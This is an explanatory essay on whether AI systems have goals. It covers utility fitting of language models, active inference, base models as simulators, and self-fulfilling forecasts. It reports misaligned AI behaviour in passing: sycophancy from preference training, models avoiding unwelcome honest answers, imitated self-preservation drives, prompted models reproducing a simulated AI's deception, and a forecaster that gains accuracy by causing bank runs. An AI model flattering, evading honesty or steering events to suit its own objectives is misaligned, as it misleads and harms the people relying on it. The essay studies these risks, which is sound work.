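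A model may give different answers to the same question, so they fitted a bell curve of utilities to each outcome instead of a single number. If the curves for outcomes x and y have means μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the predicted chance that the model picks x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, for example, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

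These utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The value that larger models placed on lotteries was also closer to the lotteries' expected utility. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

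Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity with a linear formula. This suggests that the utilities correspond to something inside the model, although it doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose.

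Part of the good fit follows from how language models choose words. A model gives each possible next word a score and picks one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which the scores are utilities and the randomness is noise. Some set of utilities therefore fits the answer to any single question, so the real test is whether the utilities stay the same when the question changes.

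Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' rankings of the investments were almost perfectly consistent, and they preferred higher returns and lower risk. But changing an option's position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts rarely altered a choice unless the model was close to indifferent.

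Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika and colleagues' claim more directly. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a better version to a worse one, it should choose the better version over any given unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses the worse one.

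When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But the win rates against a rival never fell across the seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. That share ranged from 10.1% for a model with no assistant training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

This test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, and the win rates did mostly follow an upward trend. Even so, the results don't support the claim that coherence simply increases with scale. Among three GPT-5.4 models, the medium-sized one was the most coherent, and reasoning helped all three:

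| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

### Whether models work for what they prefer

A person who wants something will usually make some effort to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: political policies, and lives saved across religions, countries and animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

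The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the panel could detect a difference in quality.

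| Difference between the prompts | Piece counted as the winner | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without a direct appeal to effort | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

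The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The appeals to effort produced better work, so the models had room to improve. They also wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the outcomes.

These results are hard to explain if the models were maximising the fitted utilities. If effort doesn't lower a model's utility, it should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing. If effort does lower its utility, it should work harder for outcomes it values more. The models did neither, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. The utilities therefore predict how a model answers questions about its preferences, but not how well it writes.

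The experiment doesn't show that the models have no goals. A model might not believe that the sponsor exists, or might not connect the quality of its writing with its chance of winning. It might also have a different goal, such as doing what the user asks. That goal would explain both results, because an appeal to effort changes what the user is asking for and a high-ranked prize doesn't. Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the latest frontier models.

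Other experiments suggest that preferences do affect some kinds of behaviour. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when completing a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. This result limits how far Zhou and Ackerman's generalises but doesn't contradict it, because they measured the quality of a single piece of writing rather than persistence.

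Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model had to choose between converting a number of temperatures to Celsius and converting twice as many. The 20 models chose the shorter option more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative outputs were equally long. This difference was greater in more capable models. The models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

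More capable models also had fewer preference cycles in these experiments, but part of this trend may come from weaker models that simply favour the first or second option. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, the trend for choices between occupational tasks was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the results that include all the models, because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause.

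Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, examined decisions with uncertain outcomes. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals best explained each model's decisions. These penalties, combined with the stated probabilities, matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. The penalties that the models reported matched only 24% to 60%.

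When Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the prompt, the models' decisions became more consistent, but the utilities that best explained them also changed. The models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. An ideal utility maximiser would keep the same utilities and apply them to the new probability, so the separation between beliefs and goals in Savage's theorem holds only loosely for these models.

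*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when models move from answering questions to playing games. It uses preferences fitted to the models' answers to predict the final round of each game, when there are no future moves to plan for. The predictions differed most consistently from the results in how much money the models obtained for themselves. A utility function that fits a model's answers to a questionnaire may therefore need new values to fit the same model's behaviour in a game.

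## Agents as predictors that act to make predictions true

The utility account uses probabilities for what may happen and utilities for what an agent wants, while the prediction account uses probabilities for both. The prediction account comes from *active inference*, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed for the brain. In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

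Levine compares the two accounts for agents like the corridor robot, which see their surroundings only partially:

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Which states produce which observations, and how actions change the state | The same |
| New belief after an observation | The exact answer from Bayes's rule | The closest belief the agent can represent |
| Goal | A utility for each complete history | A probability for each observation |
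| Choice of policy | Highest expected utility | Lowest *expected free energy* |

### From Ashby to Friston

Histories of the theory usually start with the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as inference. The brain receives only sensory signals and has to work out what caused them. Seth, in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), argues that Ashby is a better starting point, because Helmholtz's view leaves little room for action. Friston's *free energy principle* restates, in terms of probability, Ashby's idea that an organism must keep its essential variables within limits. To stay alive, an organism must keep its average surprise low over the long run, because very improbable sensory states tend to be ones it can't survive, like those of a fish out of water.

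In Seth's version of the theory, perception exists to support regulation. If blood sugar falls unexpectedly, the brain can reduce the mismatch with its prediction by revising its estimate (which the person feels as hunger), by breaking down fat, or by getting the person to eat something sweet. Seth thinks the theory applies more naturally to the inside of the body than to the outside world, because an unexpected level of blood oxygen is probably bad, while an unexpected sight may be welcome.

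Seth uses Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that a regulator must contain a model, which is more than the theorem proves. But Seth allows that the model can be implicit, as in the spinning governor that kept steam engines at a constant speed. Explicit inference becomes worthwhile when the same sensation could have several causes.

### Changing beliefs to fit the world

Suppose a device reads a thermometer in a room with a window it can't see. It gives a probability of 0.2 to the window being open. According to its world model, the reading will be "cold" with probability 0.9 if the window is open and 0.1 if it is closed. The total probability of a cold reading is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The reading is cold, so the device's surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.347. (All the logarithms here are natural ones.)

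Bayes's rule gives the new probability that the window is open as 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. This is easy with two states, but the total of 0.26 is a sum over every possible state, and in a realistic world there are far too many to add up. The active predictor avoids that sum by giving each candidate belief q a score called its *variational free energy*:

F(q) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(x, z)]

Here z is a state of the world, x is the observation, and p(x, z) is the probability that the agent gave in advance to the two together. Levine shows that the score also equals

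F(q) = KL(q ‖ Bayes's answer) − ln p(x)

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never lower than the surprise, −ln p(x), and equals it only if the belief q is the exact Bayesian posterior. The agent can look for the belief with the lowest free energy without calculating p(x).

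Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split the score into two costs. One is the misfit between the belief and the observation, and the other is the distance between the belief and what the agent believed before. For the device, they come to:

| New belief that the window is open | Misfit with the reading | Change from the old belief | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
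| 0.2 (no change) | 1.863 | 0 | 1.863 |
| 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.223 | 1.427 |
| 0.692 (Bayes's answer) | 0.781 | 0.566 | 1.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.146 | 1.471 |

A device that could store only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would settle on 0.5. The account therefore covers agents with limited memory and computing power.

### Changing the world to fit the goal

No belief can bring the free energy below 1.347, because that is how surprising the reading was. To get less surprising readings in future, the agent has to act. It can't yet know what it will observe, so it scores each policy by its *expected free energy*. Levine writes this, for a single step, as

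G = E[−ln g(x)] − I(z; x)

The first term is the expected surprise of the next observation, with surprise measured under the goal distribution g instead of the agent's forecast. I(z; x) is the amount of information about the state of the world that the agent expects to get from the observation. Over several steps, the agent adds up the scores. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a technical introduction from Friston's group, reverses the sign so that higher is better and describes the same quantity as expected value plus expected information gain.

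Suppose the device's goal distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" a probability of 0.1. A warm reading then has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and a cold one has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The device can turn on the heater at once, which produces a warm reading with probability 0.8 and tells it nothing about the window. Or it can check the window first. The reading will then be warm with probability only 0.6, but it will bring 0.5 units of information. (A full answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would bring ln 2, or 0.693.)

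| | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat now | 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Check first | 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984 | 0.5 | 0.484 |

The lower score wins, so the device checks first. An agent that maximised only the expected value of ln g would heat now.

The utility maximiser in this comparison plans only one step ahead. If it planned further ahead, it might also check the window first, provided that knowing about the window would help it warm the room later. It values information only for such help, and it has to plan ahead to work out when information will help. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. The substitute can go wrong, because the active predictor would check the window even if nothing it learned could affect what it did next.

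Seth distinguishes several kinds of active inference. Usually an agent acts to confirm its predictions, but it can also look for evidence against them, or for evidence that would decide between rival hypotheses. Seth's example of the last kind is a robot that has several competing models of its own body and makes the movements that will best distinguish between them.

### Goals and utilities

We can translate a goal distribution g into a utility function by setting u(x) = ln g(x). The expected surprise is then the expected utility with a minus sign. Conversely, with a finite set of observations, we can turn any utility function into a goal distribution by raising e to the power of each utility and rescaling the results to sum to one. The two accounts nearly coincide in chess, because both players can see the whole board. If we ignore uncertainty about the opponent, no observation brings any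 information, and expected free energy reduces to expected utility.

The translation has a limit when there is something to learn. Doubling every utility changes no choices in the utility account, but doubling ln g can change what the device does. After doubling and rescaling, the goal distribution is 0.988 for warm and 0.012 for cold, and the expected surprise is 0.891 for heating and 1.770 for checking. The information from checking is still worth 0.5, which reduces its score to 1.270. Heating has the lower score, 0.891, so the device now heats instead of checking.

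Much less than a doubling is enough to change the choice, since the device switches to heating once the goal probability of warm exceeds about 0.924. The figure of 0.9 therefore both ranks warm above cold and sets how much warmth the device will give up for information. An observer could not learn that rate from the device's choices between lotteries over warm and cold, and would have to watch it trade warmth for information.

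### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent wanting to avoid surprise should shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. This is usually called the dark-room problem, a name that comes from *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012).

The dark-room objection would succeed against an agent that measured surprise by its own forecasts. Adding the information term would not give such an agent a reason to leave the room. An observation can't provide more information than the agent's uncertainty about that observation, so expected surprise minus information can't be less than zero, and a perfectly predictable room already achieves that minimum.

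How surprising an agent finds a situation depends on its goal distribution. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an agent's model includes expectations it may have inherited, such as not being dehydrated. Most agents would be very surprised to be locked in a dark room, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might not be.

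Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives the objection a Darwinian form. A male funnel-web spider spends almost its whole life in a den, ambushing prey. It has to leave to mate, because no female will come to it. Each day in the den keeps its surprise low, but a male that never leaves has no offspring. Seth had answered earlier versions of the objection by noting that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same.

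A defender can still say that the spider's goal distribution includes mating, so spending its whole life in the den would surprise it. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, an essay on the 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, argues along these lines that what an agent minimises has to be worked out case by case. But if biologists infer the goal distribution from what the spider does, the theory fits both a spider that leaves the den and one that stays, just as some utility function fits any behaviour. To predict what the spider will do, they need separate evidence about its goal.

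*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) also argues that the dark room problem is easy to dismiss by appealing to the agent's model. But it rejects another common answer, that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. By that standard, an agent that expected to be in the dark would be just as "optimistic" when it stayed.

Godfrey-Smith's other example is harder to accommodate. Some corals respond to environmental cues by releasing their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. If other corals of the same species release theirs at the same time, fertilisation can follow. A coral can get the timing right or wrong, but it never senses the result, so better timing doesn't make its later sensations less surprising.

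A utility function over complete histories can cover events that the agent never observes, but a goal distribution over observations can't. A defender of active inference could give the coral a preference for the sensation of releasing its eggs on cue, but this would leave out whether the eggs are fertilised, which is what makes the timing good or bad. Millidge and colleagues mention versions of active inference that put preferences on the hidden states of the world, which could include fertilisation. In those versions, action is no longer only about controlling sensations.

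One could also reply that the result affects natural selection even if the coral doesn't register it. Godfrey-Smith answers that "prediction" is then only a metaphor and doesn't constrain what an individual coral does.

### Whether a goal is really a prediction

The device's goal distribution gives warm a probability of 0.9, while its forecast of what will happen if it heats the room gives warm 0.8. Both are probability distributions, but they should respond differently to evidence. After a month of cold readings, a good forecaster would predict more cold, but the device's goal should not change, or the device would stop trying to warm the room. A critic can therefore say that active inference has only renamed goals as predictions.

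Many defenders accept the distinction between beliefs and desires. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) treat the agent's probabilities for hidden states as its beliefs and its goal distribution as its desires. Millidge and colleagues go further and recommend two separate models, an accurate one for forecasting and a copy deliberately biased towards what the agent wants. An agent with only the biased model would have trouble making accurate forecasts.

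Seth describes how a prediction might cause a movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts what the raised arm will feel like, and reflexes contract the muscles until the prediction is correct. For this to work, the brain must briefly give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still down. Otherwise it would correct the prediction instead of moving the arm.

Control theory suggests a related objection, that predicting an outcome doesn't bring it about. A forecast of 20° won't warm a room without a heater that responds to the difference between 20° and the actual temperature.

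This is a good objection to the slogan that agents make their predictions true, but the mathematics contains the missing step. The goal distribution in the heating example has no effect until the device compares the scores of its two policies and acts on the result. An older form of active inference also includes the error. In that form, as Millidge and colleagues describe it, the agent acts directly to lower its current free energy.

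The toy room shows how close this is to ordinary feedback. Suppose the goal distribution for the temperature T is a bell curve centred on 20° with a variance of 2.5. Apart from a constant, the surprise is (T − 20)²/5. Its slope is 0.4(T − 20), so a device that supplies heat in proportion to how fast warming would reduce the surprise follows the rule

heat = 0.4(20 − T)

This is the same rule the simple controller follows. The centre of the goal distribution is the setpoint, and a narrower distribution means a higher gain. Both descriptions fit the controller's behaviour equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is more useful.

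### Two ways to describe a thermostat

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers the control description. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he poses a quiz about what happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, if either one is enough, or if the heater can start only once an hour. The quiz is easy for someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device, but someone who thinks of it as predicting a constant temperature will probably struggle or quietly go back to thinking about feedback.

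Byrnes also distinguishes explicit predictions from implicit ones. A weather-forecasting supercomputer predicts explicitly, because it produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat produces no such signal, and if we still call it a predictor, the term no longer distinguishes systems that can build a model and use it to plan.

Prediction and action also differ in how a system can learn from its errors. When a forecast fails, the system observes what happened instead and can correct its model directly. A failed action doesn't reveal which action would have been better, so the system has to find out by trial and error. Byrnes argues that the brain must therefore use at least partly different algorithms for prediction and action, even though one equation may cover both.

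*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that control theory works for systems that engineers design, but suggests that it gives a very incomplete picture of brains and large neural networks, which develop through growth or training. That may be right, but it doesn't show that active inference gives a better picture. Byrnes had asked for a specific claim about the brain that is easier to see with the free energy principle than without it.

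Byrnes calls the free energy principle a tautology, and many of its supporters agree. A commenter on Byrnes's post says that the principle covers even rocks, since a rock's temperature can count as its inference about the temperature around it. The commenter distinguishes the principle from active inference, which they describe as a substantive theory of how agents work. The principle excludes hardly anything, but the newer form of active inference requires an agent to have more than one policy to score, which rules out the rock, the doorstop and the simple thermostat. The thermostat qualifies only under the older form of the theory.

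### Where expected free energy comes from

The theory's supporters often present expected free energy as variational free energy extended into the future. They argue that an organism must minimise free energy, so it must choose policies that will minimise it later, and that curiosity follows from this without a separate assumption.

Millidge and colleagues show that the argument doesn't work. They extend variational free energy to future observations while keeping its two main properties: it compares the agent's updated belief with its model, and it is an upper bound on surprise. The resulting *free energy of the future* gives no bonus for information. If the agent's inference is exact, it equals the expected surprise alone. In the heating example, the expected surprise is 0.545 for heating and 0.984 for checking, so the device would heat.

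The free energy of the future can also be split into two terms, like the variational free energy in the window example. The term that penalizes changing one's belief then becomes the expected information gain, with a plus sign. Since lower values are preferred, Millidge and colleagues conclude that minimizing the free energy of the future discourages exploration. To get expected free energy from it, one must subtract the information gain, which adds curiosity as a separate assumption.

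Subtracting it also means that expected free energy is no longer an upper bound on expected surprise. It is normally lower than the expected surprise, so reducing it need not reduce the surprise. The device chose to check because checking had the lower expected free energy (0.484 against 0.545), but checking raised its expected surprise from 0.545 to 0.984.

Another derivation starts from the physics of systems that settle into a steady pattern. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), expected free energy is an upper bound on surprise while the system approaches that pattern, and equals surprise once the system reaches it. Millidge and colleagues think this derivation only replaces one problem with another, because the physical quantity it starts from must then be justified.

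Their own proposal is that an agent should minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants. The formula contains the same information term as expected free energy, and once an observation has arrived it turns back into variational free energy, so one quantity serves for both perception and planning. But it can lead to different choices. With exact inference, the score is the divergence between the predicted observations and the goal distribution:

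| | Expected free energy | Divergence from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat now (warm with probability 0.8) | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| Check first (warm with probability 0.6) | 0.484 | 0.311 |
| A heater that never fails (warm with probability 1) | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Under the new rule, the device heats the room. It also chooses the unreliable heater over one that never fails, because a goal of 0.9 now means a cold reading one time in ten. A designer who wanted the room to always be warm would have to set the goal much closer to 1.

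Expected free energy may still be a good way to choose actions. A bonus for information can help an agent explore, and reinforcement learning researchers have often added one. But if the bonus is a design choice, the theory doesn't show that every agent must be curious.

### Markov blankets and the edge of the agent

An account of agents also has to specify where an agent ends and its environment begins. The free energy principle does this with *Markov blankets*, a concept from statistics. The blanket of a set of variables is a second set that screens off the first from everything else, so someone who knows the blanket's values can learn nothing more about the first set from anything outside. In the integral controller that kept a value for stored heat, the thermometer readings and heater settings form the blanket. Someone with a full record of them could learn nothing more about the stored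 value by examining the room.

Another comment under Byrnes's post defends this approach, arguing that reinforcement learning takes an agent's sensors and actions as given, and so can't determine whether a person's mind ends at the skull, at the fingertips or at the things arranged on a desk. The commenter thinks a Markov blanket might at least answer this precisely, although the idea still needs work. Byrnes instead concludes that a boundary so hard to define is probably arbitrary, and that someone who understands a robot's algorithm can predict the robot without settling where it ends.

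The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues have made a more technical criticism. In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model and depends on which variables the modeller includes, but writers on the free energy principle often treat it as a physical boundary between an organism and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only the statistical use, and that the physical use needs assumptions beyond the mathematics.

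Even if blankets were physical boundaries, having one would not be enough to make a system an agent, though it may be necessary. A rock's surface is a plausible blanket for its interior, and the walls of the toy room are a plausible blanket for the controller and the air it heats.

### Defining AI agency by active inference

Wilson and colleagues propose active inference as a definition of agency for AI systems. They require that a system act on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its world model, and that an observer be able to trace the actions back to those internal states. A system built on active inference has explicit probabilities for all of these, so it meets the requirements by design.

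The demonstration is a simulated T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. Each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can go left or right, which is final, or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. It looks only one step ahead, but the cue is worth one bit of information (0.693 nats) to the agent, so it visits the cue and then gets the cheese. A utility maximiser that looked two steps ahead would do the same without valuing information for its own sake.

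Wilson and colleagues measure the agent's agency by its *empowerment*, the most information its choice of action could carry about its next observation. In this maze, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions with distinguishable results.

| Where the agent is | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2 (left and right look equally risky) | 1 bit |
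| After going left or right | 1 | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

They call these intermediate, low and high agency. They suggest that physical constraints are enough to govern systems with no agency, while governing systems with high agency means shaping their preferences. But a single agent can have all three scores in one short task, depending on where it goes, and a chess engine with only one legal move would have no agency for that turn. Empowerment therefore measures the agent's situation at least as much as the agent.

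Wilson and colleagues themselves point out other difficulties. In a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum from the start. If the measure accounted for the agent's preferences, an agent that wanted the cheese would always score zero, because it would do only one thing.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing curiosity against empowerment. Curiosity drives it towards situations that its model predicts badly, and empowerment towards situations that it can control. Kapelko argues that together these cover familiar intermediate goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, but admits that the definition has rather weak formal grounds. One weakness is in the central formula, where the agent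 minimises a weighted sum that includes empowerment. Unless empowerment's weight is negative, the agent would seek less control instead of more.

Both proposals start from systems with explicit beliefs and preferences, or from an ideal formula. Most AI systems now in use have neither built in. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* tries to apply the idea to language models, whose training already rewards good prediction. It treats their text, and whatever that text triggers in the surrounding software, as actions that close a control loop with the environment.

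## Systems that only predict

In active inference, an agent can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. The first and longest stage of a language model's training rewards only better predictions. Developers call the resulting model a *base model* and train it further to make a chat assistant. A base model is therefore a good test of whether prediction alone can make a system an agent.

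### How a base model learns

A training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and gives the model the words up to some point. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program looks up the word that actually comes next, calculates the surprise, and adjusts the network slightly so that the model would give that word a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

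Suppose "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" in 60% of passages and with "sofa" in the other 40%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average surprise of 0.673. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average surprise of 0.984. Levine splits this average into two parts. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, which is 0 for the first model and 0.311 for the second. The other is the entropy of human writing, here 0.673, which the model can't affect.

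The passages used in training already exist, so a model's predictions can't change the next word in them. If the model could get everyone to write "mat", the entropy would fall to zero and so could its surprise. But within training, a tendency to make the world more predictable has no effect on the loss, so training never strengthens it.

When someone uses a language model to write, its outputs start to affect its later inputs. The software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next word. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes the rest of the text very easy to predict. But training did not reward them for making text predictable, because people wrote the training text and the models' outputs did not change it.

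### Simulating an agent

Before language models became capable, AI safety researchers often sorted future systems into agents with a built-in goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators* (2023) describes these types and summarizes a 2022 argument by the pseudonymous writer janus that GPT models are none of them. Janus sees a model like GPT as a simulator, which can simulate a character who pursues a goal without having that goal itself, and can also simulate a process that has no goal.

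A good base model should continue the record of a chess game between grandmasters with strong moves and one between beginners with weak moves, because those are the moves each record would probably contain. A chess engine would try to win both games. The model's apparent goal changes with the prompt, although the network stays the same.

In a 2023 paper on conditioning predictive models, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered how people might use such a model safely. The user writes a prompt, such as the opening of a careful research report, whose most likely continuation is useful text. The researchers warned that if the prompt implies work far beyond human ability, the model may predict that an AI wrote that work. It would then produce what that AI would write, including any deception.

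The simulator view explains much about base models, but it offers limited reassurance. If someone connects a simulated hacker to a real computer, the hacker's commands will run whether or not the network "really" wants anything. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also suspect that models trained to imitate people pick up human drives such as self-preservation (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*).

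### What later training changes

Few people use base models directly. Levine lists the stages that usually follow: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks.

In this last stage, the model might write a whole program, which the training software then runs against a set of tests. If the program passes, the software makes the choices that led to it more likely. Training now selects outputs for what they achieve instead of how well they match existing text, so even a solution that no person would have written can earn the reward.

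Training on human preferences does this too, because an answer can affect the evaluator who scores it. Flattery may raise the score without improving the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a Canadian non-profit developing a purely predictive system, traces sycophancy to this kind of training.

A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects agents to emerge more readily from some training methods than from others. The commenter ranks highest a system that takes many actions per second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for current language models ranks lower, with shorter tasks and looser ties to the outside world. Systems whose training objective depends only on their outputs, and not on what those outputs cause, rank lowest. This ordering is plausible, but it describes what training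 favours and doesn't show what any particular model has learned.

### A forecast that makes itself true

A system that only makes forecasts can still influence events if people read them. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If p is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.05. Otherwise they panic, and the true chance is 0.99.

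We can score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This score is the negative of surprise, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.199 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.399 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.515 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.056 |

The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both self-fulfilling, since each is exactly right once the forecaster publishes it, but 0.99 gets the better score.

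This scoring rule normally rewards honesty. If the chance of a run were 0.05 whatever the forecaster published, publishing 0.05 would give the best expected score. The expected surprise is again a divergence plus an entropy. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the divergence, but here the forecast also affects the entropy. Whether a run will happen is easier to predict when its chance is 99% than when it is 5%, so a forecast that causes the panic gets a better expected score.

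Suppose a company tests two versions of its forecaster on 100 such banks each. The first always publishes 0.05. About 5 of its banks suffer runs, and its total score is about −19.9. The second always publishes 0.99. About 99 of its banks suffer runs, and its total score is about −5.6. If the company keeps the more accurate version, it keeps the one that causes bank runs, even though nobody at the company wants them.

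The score favours predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. If the chance of a run among calm depositors were 0.001, a forecast of 0.001 would score −0.008 and selection would favour calm. Selecting for accuracy creates the incentive behind the dark-room problem, because a world with little uncertainty is the easiest to forecast.

### Which training methods reward steering

Machine-learning researchers call this subject *performative prediction*, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. In this literature, a forecast is *stable* if it is the best forecast for the world it produces, and *optimal* if no other forecast would score better in the world that the other forecast would produce. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal. Whether a training method rewards steering depends on whether it searches for stable or optimal forecasts.

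| How developers train or choose the forecaster | Does this reward causing a run? |
| --- | --- |
| Train it on past records that its forecasts could not affect | No |
| Retrain it on new records after each publication | No, but its forecasts may still drift towards one |
| Keep the version with the best score after publication | Yes |
| Use reinforcement learning on the scores of published forecasts | Yes |

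Retraining leads to a stable forecast that depends on the first forecast. If the first forecast is 0.3, depositors stay calm, about 5% of the banks in the new records have suffered runs, and the next forecast is 0.05. If the first forecast is 0.6, depositors panic, and the next forecast is 0.99. Retraining can end in a panic even though it never compares the scores of the two stable forecasts.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rule out the last two methods in the table. In their design, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on its errors after release. Developers can include data on what happened after a release in a later run. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, but training may not adjust it to bring about the effects that would be easiest to predict.

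This leaves open which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues want a separate program to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts using written rules that people can inspect. The program could, for example, choose the forecast with the lower probability of harm, which here is 0.05. Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling. Suppose a high accident forecast makes a factory's managers take precautions, so that the probability of an accident is 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.4, and the program can only choose the one with the smallest error.

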